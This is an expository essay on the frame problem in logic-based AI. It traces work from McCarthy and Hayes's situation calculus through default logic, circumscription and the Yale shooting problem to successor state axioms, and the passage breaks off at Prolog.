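# The frame problem in classical AI, and whether open-world competence is the right test of it

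## How the problem arose in 1969

The frame problem, first in artificial intelligence and later in philosophy, is about keeping track of a changing world. In its narrow form, it is the problem of using logic to describe the effects of an action without also listing everything the action does not affect. The wide form is about thinking in general, and how an agent can use what is relevant to a decision without examining everything it knows. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* associates the narrow form with most AI researchers and the wide one with many philosophers.

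People still use the name "frame problem" for both a logical problem and the broader one that the philosophers Daniel Dennett and Jerry Fodor developed from it. *Evaluating Large Language Models on the Frame and Symbol Grounding Problems* (2025), for example, moves from the first to the second within a few lines. The logical problem came first, and arose from an attempt to prove that a person could make a telephone call.

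### A program that acts on proofs

*Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence*, by the computer scientists McCarthy and Hayes (1969), describes a program that would decide what to do by proving that a plan will reach its goal. The program would hold its knowledge as sentences in a logical language and carry out the plan it found. McCarthy had described an early version of such a program, the Advice Taker, ten years earlier.

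McCarthy and Hayes split intelligence into two parts. The "epistemological" part is a representation of the world from which the solution to a problem follows. The "heuristic" part is the mechanism that finds the solution. They thought most AI research had gone into the heuristic part, and their paper dealt only with the epistemological part. To separate the two, they imagined a program called the Missouri program, whose motto is "Show me". It does no searching of its own. A human presents a proof one step at a time, and the program checks each step. If the proof shows that the program should do something, the program does it.

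The Missouri program can't fail because it is too slow or not clever enough to find the answer, since finding the answer is the human's job. If nobody can prove to it that a perfectly good plan will work, then the fault lies in the sentences it has to reason from. The frame problem first showed up as a fault of this kind. (McCarthy and Hayes also looked at simpler routes to intelligence, such as machines that learn to predict the next item in a sequence, and thought them badly suited to expressing what people know about the world.)

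Their notation, the situation calculus, has three main parts. A situation is the complete state of the universe at an instant. Nobody could describe one in full, so the program only ever has some facts about a situation. A fluent is a property or relation whose value can differ between situations, such as where a cup is. Formally, it is a function that takes a situation and returns a value. For example, raining(x, s) is true if it is raining at place x in situation s. The third part is the function result(p, σ, s), which returns the situation that results when person p carries out action σ in situation s.

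With these in hand, a law about what actions achieve becomes an ordinary formula. Their first example is about opening a safe with a key. With the names spelled out, it comes to this:

at(p, safe, s) ∧ has(p, key, s) ∧ fits(key, safe) → open(safe, result(p, unlock(safe, key), s))

In words, if in situation s a person p is at the safe and has a key that fits it, then the safe is open in the situation that results when p unlocks it with the key. Researchers now use the term "effect axiom" for a formula like this, which describes the change an action causes.

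A plan with several steps requires nested result terms. If s0 is the starting situation, the situation after two actions is result(p, second action, result(p, first action, s0)). The conditions on the left of an effect axiom must hold in the situation where the action begins, so the second action's conditions must hold after the first action ends.

### The telephone call

In the example, p wants to talk to q and plans to look up q's number in the phone book and then dial it. A plan to "dial q's number" is useless to someone who doesn't know the number, so McCarthy and Hayes first added a term for p's idea of the number. In the revised plan, p looks q up and then dials whatever p believes the number to be.

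They wrote down what seemed to be enough. In the starting situation s0, p has a phone book and a telephone, the book lists q, and q is at home. Two effect axioms cover the actions:

- Looking up: if p has the phone book and the book lists q, then after looking q up, p's idea of q's number is q's actual number.
- Dialling: if q is at home and p has a telephone, then after dialling q's number, p is in conversation with q.

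In the proof, s1 is the situation after the lookup. The conditions for looking up hold in s0, so p has the right number in mind in s1. The next step is to apply the dialling axiom in s1, which requires that q be at home and p have a telephone in s1. But the premises include these two facts only for s0, and nothing carries them forward to s1, so the proof cannot continue.

The premises are true and omit nothing about how telephones work, but they are compatible with a world in which consulting a phone book makes telephones disappear, as Schubert (1990) pointed out when retelling the example in *Monotonic Solution of the Frame Problem in the Situation Calculus*. They are also compatible with a world in which the lookup sends q out of the house. The object in p's possession does remain a telephone after the lookup, with no further premise needed, because McCarthy and Hayes wrote that fact without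 a situation in it, so it holds in every situation. The problem arises only for fluents, the facts that the notation allows to change, because it has to be proved that they stay the same.

The repair was to strengthen the axiom for looking up. Writing s′ for the situation after the lookup, and leaving out the parts about the phone book and the number, the addition amounts to this:

at(q, y, s) ∧ has(p, x, s) → at(q, y, s′) ∧ has(p, x, s′)

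After the lookup, q is still wherever q was before, and p still has whatever p had before. With these two hypotheses added, the proof goes through. McCarthy and Hayes called them "quite ad hoc". They had chosen these two facts because the proof failed without them. If the plan had also required the lights to be on, they would have had to add another hypothesis, that reading a phone book doesn't switch the lights off.

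A frame axiom is a formula under which a given action leaves a given fluent unchanged. The repaired lookup axiom contains two frame axioms.

Schubert further objected that frame axioms like these are implausible wherever there is more than one agent. While p is leafing through the book, q may well go out, and somebody may walk off with the telephone. Schubert's point that some of these conditions are false is separate from the concern in the 1969 paper about having to write so many of them.

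### Counting the conditions

One phone call needed two extra conditions. McCarthy and Hayes generalised that with n actions and m fluents, they "might have to write down mn such conditions". For 100 actions and 500 fluents, the maximum is 50,000, one for each pair of action and fluent. The number needed is lower because some actions change some fluents. If each action changes five fluents, 500 of the pairs are effects, and the other 49,500 each need a condition saying that the action leaves the fluent unchanged.

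A smaller case shows where the formulas come from. McCarthy went back to the problem in a draft of *The Frame Problem Today* (1987), which concedes that the 1969 paper had not explained it clearly enough and suggests that "persistence problem" might be a better name. The draft has two actions, moving a block and painting a block, and two fluents, location and colour. Two effect axioms are enough for the changes. Then come four frame axioms:

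| | Colour | Location |
|---|---|---|
| Moving a block | Every block keeps its colour | Every other block stays where it is |
| Painting a block | Every other block keeps its colour | Every block stays where it is |

So even a fluent that an action changes needs a frame axiom for that action, because the fluent stays the same for all the other blocks. The Stanford Encyclopedia uses the same two actions but writes only two frame axioms, because it considers only the object being moved or painted. For the same reason, it estimates that "almost" mn axioms are needed in general, whereas McCarthy's example needs all mn.

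A computer can easily store 50,000 short formulas, so the complaint must be partly about what happens when the list grows. Adding one fluent to the example above means adding up to 100 new conditions, one for each action, and adding one action means adding up to 500. People don't seem to learn this way. Someone who first hears that a parcel can be insured doesn't go through every action they know and note that it leaves the insurance unchanged. McCarthy had wanted since 1960 to build systems that could take in facts independently of one another, as people do, and this is one of the standards used in the 1987 draft to judge approaches to the frame problem.

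Proof length is another problem. McCarthy imagined a robot that needs to show that a fact still holds after 1,000 actions, none of which affected it. Going through the actions one by one takes 1,000 steps. McCarthy thought a good formalism should do much better. If all the actions move blocks, and moving blocks only affects where blocks are, then a single step shows that no block has changed colour. This depends on the world being orderly. McCarthy granted that if actions affected fluents completely at random, and each effect depended on the values of all the fluents, a proof might have to trace every fluent through the entire sequence. But in such a world, people couldn't easily tell what had changed either.

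### Three ways out

McCarthy and Hayes sketched three ways to avoid writing all these conditions. They developed none of them very far.

The first gave the problem its name. In a programming language, the instruction x := 5 changes x and leaves every other variable alone, and no programmer adds a line for each of the others to protect them. McCarthy and Hayes proposed to treat fluents in the same way. A designer attaches a number of fluents to a "frame" and describes each action by the fluents it alters, and the program presumes that the rest stay as they were. When p goes from x to y, the description is:

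location(p) := tryfor(y, x)

Here tryfor(y, x) equals y if p gets there, and x if something blocks the way. The colour of the walls doesn't have to be mentioned, because assigning a value to one variable never changes another. McCarthy later explained that the word "frame" came from co-ordinate frames in geometry, where a point can change its value on one axis and keep its values on the others, or from state vectors in computer science.

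The 1987 draft works this idea out. Let c(v, ξ) stand for the contents of variable v in state ξ, and a(v, val, ξ) for the state that results from giving v the value val. The axiom that does the work is:

v1 ≠ v → c(v1, a(v, val, ξ)) = c(v1, ξ)

That one formula holds for every variable and replaces the whole table of frame axioms. However, the program must now be able to prove that two fluents are different, for instance that a block's location is not its colour. McCarthy thought this would require a number of axioms proportional to the number of fluents, rather than one for every pair, but left the proof to the reader as an exercise. He was more worried that anyone who introduces a new fluent must decide whether it is basic and, if it is, attach it to the right frame. Whoever tells the system a new fact therefore has to know how the system organises its facts, which undermines the aim of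 learning facts independently.

The word "frame" has caused some confusion. Raphael (1970), in *The Frame Problem in Problem-Solving Systems*, already described the difficulty as maintaining a suitable "frame of reference" at each stage of solving a problem, which is much looser than the original meaning. In the 1970s, Marvin Minsky used "frames" for a different idea, data structures that hold what is typical of a familiar kind of situation, such as a child's birthday party.

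The second way out began with another difficulty in the telephone example. Even with the repaired axiom, the call might not go through. The page with q's number may be missing, p may be blind, someone may have inked out the number, or the telephone company may have printed the wrong one. McCarthy and Hayes listed seven such obstacles and observed that they could add a condition to exclude each one, then think of as many more as they liked. This is the qualification problem: no one can list everything that could prevent an action from working.

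To deal with it, they introduced three operators, "normally", "consistent" and "probably", and a rule to connect them. If a statement is normally true and is consistent with everything else the program has accepted, the program may conclude that it is probably true. The dialling axiom would become: if q is at home, then *normally* p is in conversation with q after dialling. From this the program can infer that the call will probably succeed, unless its stock of sentences also includes, for example, that the phone system is broken and that no call succeeds when it is broken. Nobody has to list the obstacles beforehand, because an obstacle blocks the inference only if information about it is in the program's stock of sentences.

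McCarthy and Hayes thought that much of the frame problem might yield to the same treatment. They gave no worked example, but one would be that a person who has a telephone normally still has it after the next action. Later researchers turned this idea into formal default rules. McCarthy and Hayes admitted that their 1969 version had a weakness, because no procedure can check in every case whether a statement is consistent with a given set of sentences. They suggested relying on some particular, limited method of checking instead, and warned that the whole idea was "very tentative" and might turn out to be useless. They didn't want to attach a numerical probability to every sentence, because the information needed to set the numbers isn't ordinarily available.

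The third proposed solution, which takes up one paragraph in the paper's survey of philosophical logic, comes from Nicholas Rescher's theory of counterfactual reasoning. The program assumes that *everything* true before an action is still true after it, which will often produce a contradiction. If p has walked from the office to the shop, p is now at the shop and, by the assumption, also still at the office. The program can then use Rescher's theory to restore consistency, and whatever it gives up is what the action changed. Dropping "p is at the shop" would remove the contradiction just as well as dropping "p is at the office", so the method needs some reason to prefer the new fact to the old one. McCarthy and Hayes said they had not investigated the method in detail.

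### Indirect effects and open worlds

All three proposals presume that things stay the same unless there is a reason to think otherwise. This makes it hard to represent an action's indirect effects, a difficulty called the ramification problem. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia, a robot takes a cup containing a spoon out of a cupboard. The spoon leaves the cupboard too, although the action was only to move the cup.

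A general law can help, such as the one McCarthy and Hayes included about containment: if x is in y and y is in z, then x is in z. Suppose the robot puts the cup in the sink. If the program carries forward the fact that the spoon is in the cup, it can use the law to infer correctly that the spoon is in the sink. But if it also carries forward the fact that the spoon was in the cupboard, it will place the spoon in both the sink and the cupboard. The program has to keep one old fact about the spoon and drop the other, and a presumption that things stay the same gives it no basis for choosing between them. McCarthy and Hayes had noticed a similar problem with their assignments, since parts of a situation that change independently in some circumstances depend on each other in others. They suggested that the way the programming language ALGOL groups variables into blocks might help, but didn't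 develop the idea.

Winslett (1988) stated the three problems as questions: which facts remain true when an action takes place (the frame problem), which facts must change (the ramification problem), and when it is reasonable to assume that the action will succeed (the qualification problem). Researchers still use the distinction. *ProRAC* (2025), a paper on getting language models to reason about actions, connects the models' errors with all three problems.

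How serious the problem is depends a great deal on the setting. In a closed domain, all the objects, properties and actions are listed in advance, as they are for the table of blocks with its two actions and two fluents. An open world has no such list, and something unforeseen may matter. The abstract of McCarthy's *The Frame Problem Today* (1987) makes nearly the same distinction. It calls the frame problem "readily solved" when the actions and fluents are fixed and built into the program, and "most acute" when the system is open-ended, so that people can tell it about sorts of events and fluents that its designers never built in.

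The 50,000 conditions belong to a closed domain. They would be tedious to write by hand, but the list is finite, and a short program could generate most of it from a table of which actions affect what. No such table exists for an open world. The outcome might depend on a fluent that nobody has named yet, or on an action by someone the designer never considered, such as a neighbour who borrows p's telephone while p is still looking for the number.

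## The view that logic lacked a rule for persistence

All three of McCarthy and Hayes's proposals relied on the law of inertia, the assumption that things stay as they were unless something changes them. Many logicians who took up the frame problem after 1969 blamed classical logic's lack of a rule for persistence and tried to build logics that had one.

People who held this view objected that classical logic can't express the assumption of persistence itself, and they could say exactly why. Their objection wasn't about wrong answers, since classical logic gives the right ones with enough frame axioms. *Logic-Based Artificial Intelligence* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2003) notes that this method works even for quite complex problems.

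### Why added premises are the trouble

Classical logic is monotonic. If a conclusion follows from a set of premises, it still follows when more premises are added. Mathematics depends on this, since a theorem should still hold after another is proved.

In everyday reasoning, by contrast, a new premise can make us drop a conclusion even when we keep all the earlier premises. Hanks and McDermott (1986), in *Default Reasoning, Nonmonotonic Logics, and the Frame Problem*, give the example of a student who typically meets an adviser on Thursday afternoons. The student concludes that they will meet next Thursday, but drops this conclusion after learning that the adviser will be out of town all week. It is still true that they typically meet on Thursdays.

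The law of inertia has the same character. Suppose that, in the telephone example, classical logic let a program infer that p still has a telephone after the lookup because p had one before. By monotonicity, the conclusion would survive any new premise, including that a neighbour took the telephone in the meantime. The program would then have to accept that p both has and doesn't have a telephone. The only way to avoid this is to withhold the conclusion until the program can prove that nothing happened to the telephone, which is where the 1969 proof got stuck.

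Listing the exceptions doesn't help much. In his 1978 paper *On Reasoning by Default*, Reiter considers the rule that all birds fly except penguins, ostriches and so on. To prove that Tweety flies, a program must first prove that Tweety is none of the exceptions, which it can't do if told only that Tweety is a bird. With inertia, nobody can finish the list. Moving an object normally doesn't change its colour, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that moving it into a pot of paint does. A designer who never thought of the paint should still be able to conclude that a moved chair keeps its colour, and to add the exception later without rewriting the rest.

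So the logicians wanted non-monotonic reasoning, in which a new fact can cancel a conclusion already drawn.

### Reiter's frame default

Reiter argued that AI programs already widely reasoned this way. A traveller who finds no direct Air Canada flight from Vancouver to New York in the timetable concludes that there isn't one, although the timetable doesn't explicitly state this. For the frame problem, Reiter adopted Erik Sandewall's 1972 rule that every action leaves every relation unaffected unless it is possible to deduce otherwise. To find out where a cube is after someone has painted a box, the program tries to prove that the cube has moved. If it fails, it concludes that the cube is still in its old place.

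"Fail to prove" is circular, because what a program can prove depends on which rules it has applied, and whether a rule applies depends on what the program can prove. For example, a program might have one rule that concludes B if A is not provable, and another that concludes A if B is not provable. It ends up with B if it starts with the first rule, and with A if it starts with the second. In 1978 Reiter called theories like this "clearly unacceptable".

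Reiter (1979), in *A Logic for Default Reasoning*, which came out as a journal article in 1980, found a precise way through the circle. A default rule in this logic has a premise, a justification and a conclusion. If the program believes the premise, and the justification is consistent with everything it believes, then it may believe the conclusion. The letter M marks the justification and can be read as "it is consistent to assume that". The frame default is:

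R(x, s) : M R(x, f(x, s)) / R(x, f(x, s))

Here R is any property, and f(x, s) is the situation that results from doing action f to object x in situation s. If x has the property before the action, and it is consistent to assume that x has it afterwards, then x has it afterwards.

Reiter breaks the circle by testing a whole set of beliefs at once. A set E is an "extension" of the theory if E is exactly what can be derived from the axioms using classical logic and the defaults whose justifications are consistent with E. An extension is a stable set of beliefs that someone could hold on the basis of the axioms and defaults. A theory can have several extensions. The two circular rules above have two, one containing A and the other containing B, so Reiter's logic allows the kind of theory that the 1978 paper was meant to exclude.

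An example from Lifschitz, in *The Dramatic True Story of the Frame Default*, shows the rule at work. Alice is in a room, Bob and Carol are not, and Bob enters. With In₀ for being in the room beforehand and In₁ for being in it afterwards, the axioms are:

- In₀(Alice), ¬In₀(Bob), ¬In₀(Carol)
- Enter(Bob)
- Enter(x) → In₁(x), for every person x

Classical logic yields In₁(Bob) and nothing about where Alice and Carol are afterwards. Lifschitz adds the frame default in two forms, one for people who are in the room and one for people who are not:

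- In₀(x) : M In₁(x) / In₁(x)
- ¬In₀(x) : M ¬In₁(x) / ¬In₁(x)

| | Before | Can the default apply? | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | In | Yes, nothing contradicts her still being in the room | In |
| Carol | Out | Yes, nothing contradicts her still being outside | Out |
| Bob | Out | No, the axioms imply that he is in the room | In |

The only extension has everybody in the right place, and nobody had to write that Bob's arrival leaves Alice where she is. If a further premise puts Alice outside afterwards, because she climbed out of the window, the default for Alice no longer applies. The program then withdraws its earlier conclusion about her and keeps all the others.

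The theory also implies that Carol did not enter, although none of the axioms rules this out. The default puts Carol outside afterwards, and anyone who enters is inside afterwards. The program has therefore inferred what happened earlier from an assumption about the later situation. This is harmless here, but the same kind of backward reasoning causes the trouble in the Yale shooting problem.

### McCarthy's abnormality predicate

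McCarthy wanted the same effect without new rules of inference. His idea in *Circumscription* (1980) is that people often jump to the conclusion that the only objects with a certain property are the ones they can show to have it. He had already tried this on blocks in a short note, *The Frame Problem Considered as a Circumscription Problem* (1978), hoping to show that unmoved blocks stay put. The version that other logicians took up comes from *Applications of Circumscription to Formalizing Common Sense Knowledge* (1985) and uses a predicate Ab, for "abnormal".

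For the people in the room, a single axiom can replace both defaults:

¬Ab(x) → (In₀(x) ↔ In₁(x))

Anyone who isn't abnormal is in the room afterwards if and only if they were in it before. This axiom alone doesn't settle whether Alice is still in the room, since nothing in the theory implies that she is not abnormal. The next step is to consider only the models of the axioms (the possible states of affairs in which they are all true) where the set of abnormal things is as small as possible. Bob has to be abnormal, because he was outside and is now inside, but Alice and Carol don't. A model in which Alice and Bob are both abnormal also satisfies the axioms, but it is not minimal, because {Alice, Bob} strictly contains {Bob}. In every minimal model only Bob is abnormal, so Alice is still in the room and Carol is still outside.

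"Smaller" here refers to set inclusion rather than number, so one model is preferred to another if its abnormalities are a proper subset of the other's.

Circumscription expresses this preference as a formula. Write A(Ab, Q) for all the axioms joined together, where Q stands for the other predicates that may vary while Ab shrinks, in this case In₁ and Enter. Then the circumscribed theory is:

A(Ab, Q) ∧ ∀Ab′ ∀Q′ [A(Ab′, Q′) ∧ ∀x (Ab′(x) → Ab(x)) → ∀x (Ab(x) ↔ Ab′(x))]

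In words, the axioms are true, and they cannot be made true with only some of the present abnormalities. Conclusions follow from this formula by ordinary deduction in second-order logic, which can quantify over predicates. The method is non-monotonic because the formula is built from the complete list of axioms. Adding an axiom therefore requires a new formula, and the old conclusions may not follow from it.

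Someone must also decide which predicates may vary, and the choice makes a large difference. In McCarthy's main example, birds normally fly, while ostriches and penguins are exceptions. If the minimisation can also change which things are birds, ostriches, penguins and canaries, it removes all abnormality by making nothing a bird.

McCarthy proposed two inertia axioms as a solution to the frame problem for a world of blocks that can be moved and painted. One axiom covers location and the other covers colour, and each applies to every possible event. Moving a block makes it abnormal with respect to location, and painting it makes it abnormal with respect to colour. These are separate "aspects" of the block, so an abnormal change of colour doesn't allow its location to change too. A new action that affects neither location nor colour, such as dusting a block, needs no axiom about them.

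McCarthy included a warning in the same draft, using an example he thought of close to the deadline. Things normally don't fly, canaries normally do, and Tweety is a canary. Tweety must therefore be either an abnormal thing, because it flies, or an abnormal canary, because it doesn't. Neither option includes the other, so minimising abnormality doesn't settle whether Tweety flies. McCarthy hoped that ranking the kinds of abnormality would fix this.

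### The Yale shooting problem

Steve Hanks and Drew McDermott, at Yale University, wrote down a simple story about change, applied these logics to it, and checked what followed, which the logics' inventors had mostly not done. In the story, a person is alive, a gun is loaded, time passes, and then the gun is fired at the person. Later writers named the victim Fred, who is a person in Lifschitz's account and a turkey in the Stanford Encyclopedia's.

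Let holds(f, s) mean that fact f is true in situation s, and let ab(f, e, s) mean that something about event e happening in s stops f from being true afterwards. There are four axioms:

1. holds(alive, s0)
2. holds(loaded, result(load, s)), for every s
3. holds(loaded, s) → ab(alive, shoot, s) ∧ holds(dead, result(shoot, s)), for every s
4. holds(f, s) ∧ ¬ab(f, e, s) → holds(f, result(e, s)), for every f, e and s

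Under the first three axioms, Fred is alive at the start, loading always leaves the gun loaded, and shooting with a loaded gun leaves Fred dead and is abnormal with respect to his staying alive. The fourth axiom is the law of inertia. No axiom mentions waiting, because nothing of interest is meant to happen during the wait.

The story has four situations: s0 at the start, s1 after loading, s2 after waiting and s3 after shooting. Before any minimising, the axioms imply that Fred is alive in s0 and the gun is loaded in s1. They don't determine what is true of Fred or the gun in s2 or s3, which is the original frame problem again.

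Minimising ab forwards in time gives the expected model. Nothing makes loading abnormal with respect to Fred's being alive, so we assume it isn't, and Fred is alive in s1. Nothing makes waiting abnormal with respect to anything, so in s2 Fred is still alive and the gun is still loaded. By axiom 3, the shot is then abnormal with respect to Fred's being alive, and Fred is dead in s3.

But we can also make the assumptions in the opposite order, beginning with the shot. If we assume that the shot is *not* abnormal with respect to Fred's being alive, the contrapositive of axiom 3 implies that the gun was not loaded in s2. It was loaded in s1 by axiom 2, so axiom 4 implies that the wait was abnormal with respect to the gun's being loaded. The gun therefore becomes unloaded during the wait, and Fred survives.

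| | Expected model | Unexpected model |
|---|---|---|
| s0, at the start | Fred alive | Fred alive |
| s1, after loading | Fred alive, gun loaded | Fred alive, gun loaded |
| s2, after waiting | Fred alive, gun loaded | Fred alive, gun not loaded |
| s3, after shooting | Fred dead, gun loaded | Fred alive, gun not loaded |
| Abnormality in the story | ab(alive, shoot, s2) | ab(loaded, wait, s1) |

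(The gun stays loaded after the shot in the expected model because these axioms don't provide for its being emptied.)

Every model has at least one of the two abnormalities. If the gun is loaded in s2, axiom 3 makes the shot abnormal, and if it isn't, axiom 4 makes the wait abnormal. Each model in the table has only one of the two, so neither could lose its abnormality and still satisfy the axioms. Neither {ab(alive, shoot, s2)} nor {ab(loaded, wait, s1)} is a subset of the other, so both models are minimal.

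A circumscribed theory implies only what is true in all its minimal models. Here, it implies that Fred is alive and the gun is loaded in s1, and that Fred is alive in s2. For s3, it implies only that Fred is alive or dead.

Counting abnormalities instead of comparing sets wouldn't help, because each story has one, and it can make things worse. The version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy starts with an unloaded gun and has an axiom that firing empties it. The expected story then has three changes (the gun is loaded, Fred dies, the gun is empty), and the unexpected one has only two (the gun is loaded, then it is not). A logic that minimized the number of changes would select the unexpected story, in which Fred survives.

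### What the example showed about non-monotonic logic

Hanks and McDermott then checked whether the result depended on their choice of logic. They rewrote the problem in Reiter's default logic, keeping the four axioms but replacing circumscription with a default that treats any combination of fact, event and situation as not abnormal if that assumption is consistent. The theory had two extensions, matching the two models. They got the same result with the non-monotonic logic that McDermott had developed with Jon Doyle, and with a different way of representing time.

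Sometimes a theory should have two extensions. If Quakers are normally pacifists and Republicans normally aren't, a logic shouldn't settle whether Richard Nixon, who was both, was a pacifist. The shooting story was surprising because it had only one default, which seemed to have nothing to conflict with. Hanks and McDermott found that different applications of this default conflicted, because assuming that one thing is normal makes it possible to deduce that another isn't. People resolve the conflict by making their assumptions in order of time, earliest first. Set inclusion ignores time, and neither default logic nor McDermott's logic could specify which assumption should come first. Reiter had thought of default reasoning as choosing one extension and working inside it until new information forces a change. Hanks and McDermott objected that the logic offers no procedure for isolating one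 extension, so it can't be used to select the one in which Fred dies.

They concluded that the logics were "inherently incapable of representing this kind of default reasoning". They knew of two proposed repairs that put earlier assumptions first, and Kautz offered another the same year in *The Logic of Persistence*, but they doubted that such repairs would save the larger project. Non-monotonic logic had been attractive because one simple addition to classical logic, the same for every subject, was meant to capture default reasoning in general. If someone first has to work out which conclusions about time are sensible, and then design a special formula to produce them, the theory of reasoning is in the first step and the formula adds little.

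McCarthy replied to an earlier report by Hanks and McDermott with *Notes on "Temporal Reasoning and Default Logics"* (January 1986). He accepted that the problem was important but was surprised by such general pessimism on "the small amount of evidence you have". He suggested that revised axioms, such as ones that treat causes as objects, might work in all three logics. He argued that to show logic can't do the job, someone would have to find a general property of the reasoning that logical systems lack. He added that this had happened once already, when researchers realised that common-sense reasoning is non-monotonic and that everything they had called logic was monotonic.

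McCarthy's objection seems right about the broad conclusion. Hanks and McDermott had shown that one natural set of axioms fails in three logics, which doesn't rule out better axioms. The result was still a serious setback, because people had expected these axioms to work. According to Lifschitz, McCarthy's own blocks-world axioms also had unintended minimal models.

The frame default also had a poor reputation by 1987. In *Logic Programming Solution to the Frame Problem*, Lifschitz (2012) lists among the reasons that nobody had tried it on a specific domain, nobody had automated reasoning in default logic, and a similar default had failed a careful test by Hanks and McDermott. Lifschitz observes that the default they tested, in the Yale version of default logic, minimises abnormality, whereas Reiter's frame default has no abnormality predicate and applies directly to facts such as the gun's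 being loaded. Hanks and McDermott had therefore not shown that Reiter's rule fails.

Putting Reiter's rule in its place is not enough to fix the example, however. Suppose the effect of shooting is still written as an implication: if the gun is loaded in s2, Fred is not alive in s3. Take as the candidate set the story in which Fred lives and the gun becomes unloaded during the wait. Fred is alive in s2, and his being alive in s3 is consistent with the set, so by the frame default he is alive in s3. We can then use the implication backwards to infer that the gun was not loaded in s2, which blocks the default that would have kept it loaded. The set passes Reiter's test, so it is an extension, and Fred's death still doesn't follow. The same backward step showed that Carol had not entered the room, and one later repair was to write effects as rules that can be used only forwards.

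## Logical solutions that work, and what they assume

Two solutions to the Yale shooting problem eventually worked. One uses only classical logic and lists, for each fluent, every action that could change it. The other keeps Reiter's frame default but writes the effects of actions as one-way rules.

### Listing what could have caused a change

A frame axiom starts from an action and specifies a fluent that the action doesn't change. In 1987 Andrew Haas proposed starting instead from a change and listing the actions that could have produced it. Schubert, who developed the idea, named such formulas "explanation closure" axioms and introduced them with a line from an Isaac Asimov detective novel: the murder weapon isn't at the scene of the crime, so someone must have carried it away.

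In an example that Schubert adapted from Haas, a robot, R, is holding an object B and walks from one place to another. To show that it is still holding B afterwards, we need one axiom about how a robot can stop holding things:

holding(R, x, s) ∧ ¬holding(R, x, result(a, s)) → a = putdown(R, x) ∨ a = drop(R, x)

The axiom is that if the robot was holding x before an action and isn't holding it afterwards, the action was putting x down or dropping it. Walking is a different action from either of these (this needs an axiom too), so if the robot was holding B before its walk, it still has B afterwards.

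The proof needs no default rule or minimising. The single axiom also replaces separate frame axioms for painting, dyeing and every other action that doesn't loosen the robot's grip. Schubert expected these lists of causes to be short, since typically only a few actions change any given fluent.

Explanation closure also handles missing information better. Suppose the robot drops a vase that will break if it is fragile, and the program has no information about whether it is. Using the frame default, the program concludes that the vase is intact, because that is consistent with everything known, and therefore that it isn't fragile. With an explanation closure axiom stating that only dropping breaks things, the program draws no conclusion about whether the vase broke. If it learns that a vase broke during some unidentified action, it can infer that the robot dropped it.

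### Reiter's successor state axiom

In 1991 Reiter turned the idea into a general method. Schubert's follow-up paper, *Explanation Closure, Action Closure*, calls it an "elegant and useful extension" of explanation closure. Brachman and Levesque derive the method step by step in their lecture slides, *Actions* (2005), and their steps apply easily to the shooting story, here in a version where firing the gun empties it.

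The effect axioms are:

- loaded(result(load, s))
- ¬loaded(result(shoot, s))
- loaded(s) → ¬alive(result(shoot, s))

We first rewrite them with a variable, a, for the action:

- a = load → loaded(result(a, s))
- a = shoot → ¬loaded(result(a, s))
- a = shoot ∧ loaded(s) → ¬alive(result(a, s))

Any set of effect axioms can take this shape. For a fluent F, let P(a, s) be the condition under which action a makes F true, and N(a, s) the condition under which it makes F false. For "loaded", P is "a = load" and N is "a = shoot". For "alive", N is "a = shoot ∧ loaded(s)", and P is never satisfied, because nothing in the story brings Fred back to life. All the effect axioms for F then reduce to two formulas:

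1. P(a, s) → F(result(a, s))
2. N(a, s) → ¬F(result(a, s))

The next step is to assume that F can't change in any other way, which adds two explanation closure axioms:

3. ¬F(s) ∧ F(result(a, s)) → P(a, s)
4. F(s) ∧ ¬F(result(a, s)) → N(a, s)

In the gun example, formula 4 means that if the gun was loaded before an action and isn't loaded afterwards, the action was a shot. Brachman and Levesque point out that formulas of this kind are frame axioms written in another form. Formula 4 is equivalent to F(s) ∧ ¬N(a, s) → F(result(a, s)), which keeps F true through every action that doesn't make it false.

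We can now combine the four formulas. Suppose F is true after the action. If it was false before, the action must have made it true, by formula 3. If it was true before, the action can't have made it false, by formula 2. Conversely, F is true afterwards if the action made it true (formula 1), or if it was already true and the action didn't make it false (formula 4). So:

F(result(a, s)) ↔ P(a, s) ∨ (F(s) ∧ ¬N(a, s))

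This is the successor state axiom for F. A fluent holds after an action if and only if the action made it hold, or it held before and the action didn't stop it. The axiom is equivalent to the four formulas together as long as P and N are never both true, which means no action makes a fluent both true and false.

For the shooting story, the two axioms are:

- loaded(result(a, s)) ↔ a = load ∨ (loaded(s) ∧ a ≠ shoot)
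- alive(result(a, s)) ↔ alive(s) ∧ ¬(a = shoot ∧ loaded(s))

The only other premises are that Fred is alive in s0 and that loading, waiting and shooting are three different actions.

| | Gun | Fred |
|---|---|---|
| s1, after loading | Loaded, because the action was loading | Alive, because loading isn't shooting |
| s2, after waiting | Still loaded, because waiting isn't shooting | Still alive, for the same reason |
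| s3, after shooting | Empty, because the action was a shot | Dead, because the action was a shot and the gun was loaded |

Fred's death now follows from the axioms by ordinary deduction. The axioms rule out the gun becoming unloaded during the wait, because only a shot can unload it.

Classical logic is still monotonic, so adding an axiom can't retract anything the theory already implies. Suppose someone later adds an action of unloading the gun. The axiom above implies that a loaded gun stays loaded through any action except a shot, so simply adding "unloading empties the gun" produces a contradiction. The designer has to add the new effect to the original list of effect axioms and derive a new successor state axiom with "a ≠ shoot ∧ a ≠ unload" in it. A program can do the derivation, so the designer only has to write down effects. New information can still overturn an old conclusion, but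 only when someone rewrites the theory.

### Counting the axioms again

The example of 100 actions and 500 fluents needed up to 50,000 frame axioms. Reiter's method needs 500 successor state axioms, one for each fluent, and 100 precondition axioms, one for each action. (Brachman and Levesque estimate the original burden at twice the number of actions times the number of fluents, or 100,000 here, because staying true and staying false can each need an axiom.)

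The 600 axioms aren't unusually long either. The length of a successor state axiom is roughly proportional to the number of actions that affect its fluent. If each action changes five fluents, each axiom describes one effect on average.

The program also needs unique-name axioms, which state that actions with different names are distinct. A set of 100 actions requires 4,950 pairwise inequalities, but these all have the same form, so a general schema or a few lines of code can supply them.

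The precondition axioms are more questionable. One of Brachman and Levesque's examples is that a robot can pick up an object if and only if the robot isn't holding anything, the object isn't too heavy, and the robot is next to it. An object nailed to the floor can meet all three conditions, but the robot still can't pick it up. The "if and only if" avoids the qualification problem only by assuming that the list of conditions is complete.

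### The frame default as a computer program

The frame default became viable again through the programming language Prolog. A Prolog rule can have a condition that is satisfied when the program fails to derive something. In 1987 Nicole Bidoit and Christine Froidevaux noticed that such rules correspond to Reiter's defaults. Lifschitz remarks that partial implementations of default logic therefore already existed when Reiter's paper came out in 1980, although nobody had thought of using Prolog in that way.

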